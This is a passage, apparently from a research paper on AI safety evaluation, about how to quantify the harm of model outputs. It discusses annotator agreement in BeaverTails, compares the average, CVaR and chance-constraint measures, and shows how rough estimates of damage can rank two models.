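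Grades still only rank harm, so a grade of 4 need not mean twice the harm of a grade of 2. People may also find degrees of harm hard to judge. In *BeaverTails*, crowdworkers agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a response was safe but only 60.9% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful. Chance agreement would be about 50% in both tasks. The annotators also rated their certainty from 0 to 3, but those ratings don't measure how harmful a response is. This evidence suggests that people can judge whether a response is safe, as a chance constraint requires, more reliably than they can judge how much more harmful one response is than another, as the average and CVaR require. Clearer guidelines with examples of each grade might narrow this gap in reliability.

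The strongest anchor would be an estimate of real damage, in money, injuries or deaths. A rough estimate is enough for some comparisons. Suppose each of Model B's severe outputs does $k$ times as much damage as each of Model A's moderate ones. Model B is then worse on average if $k$ is above 10, worse by the average of the worst 1% of outputs if $k$ is above 5, and worse by the average of the worst 0.2% if $k$ is above 1. An estimate that $k$ is between 20 and 1,000 is therefore enough to show that Model B is worse by all three measures. Choosing the limit $d$ requires a much more precise estimate, because Model B's average damage varies by a factor of 50 over that range. Damage is also hardest to estimate for catastrophes, because they have few precedents and the damage depends on what the recipient does with the output.
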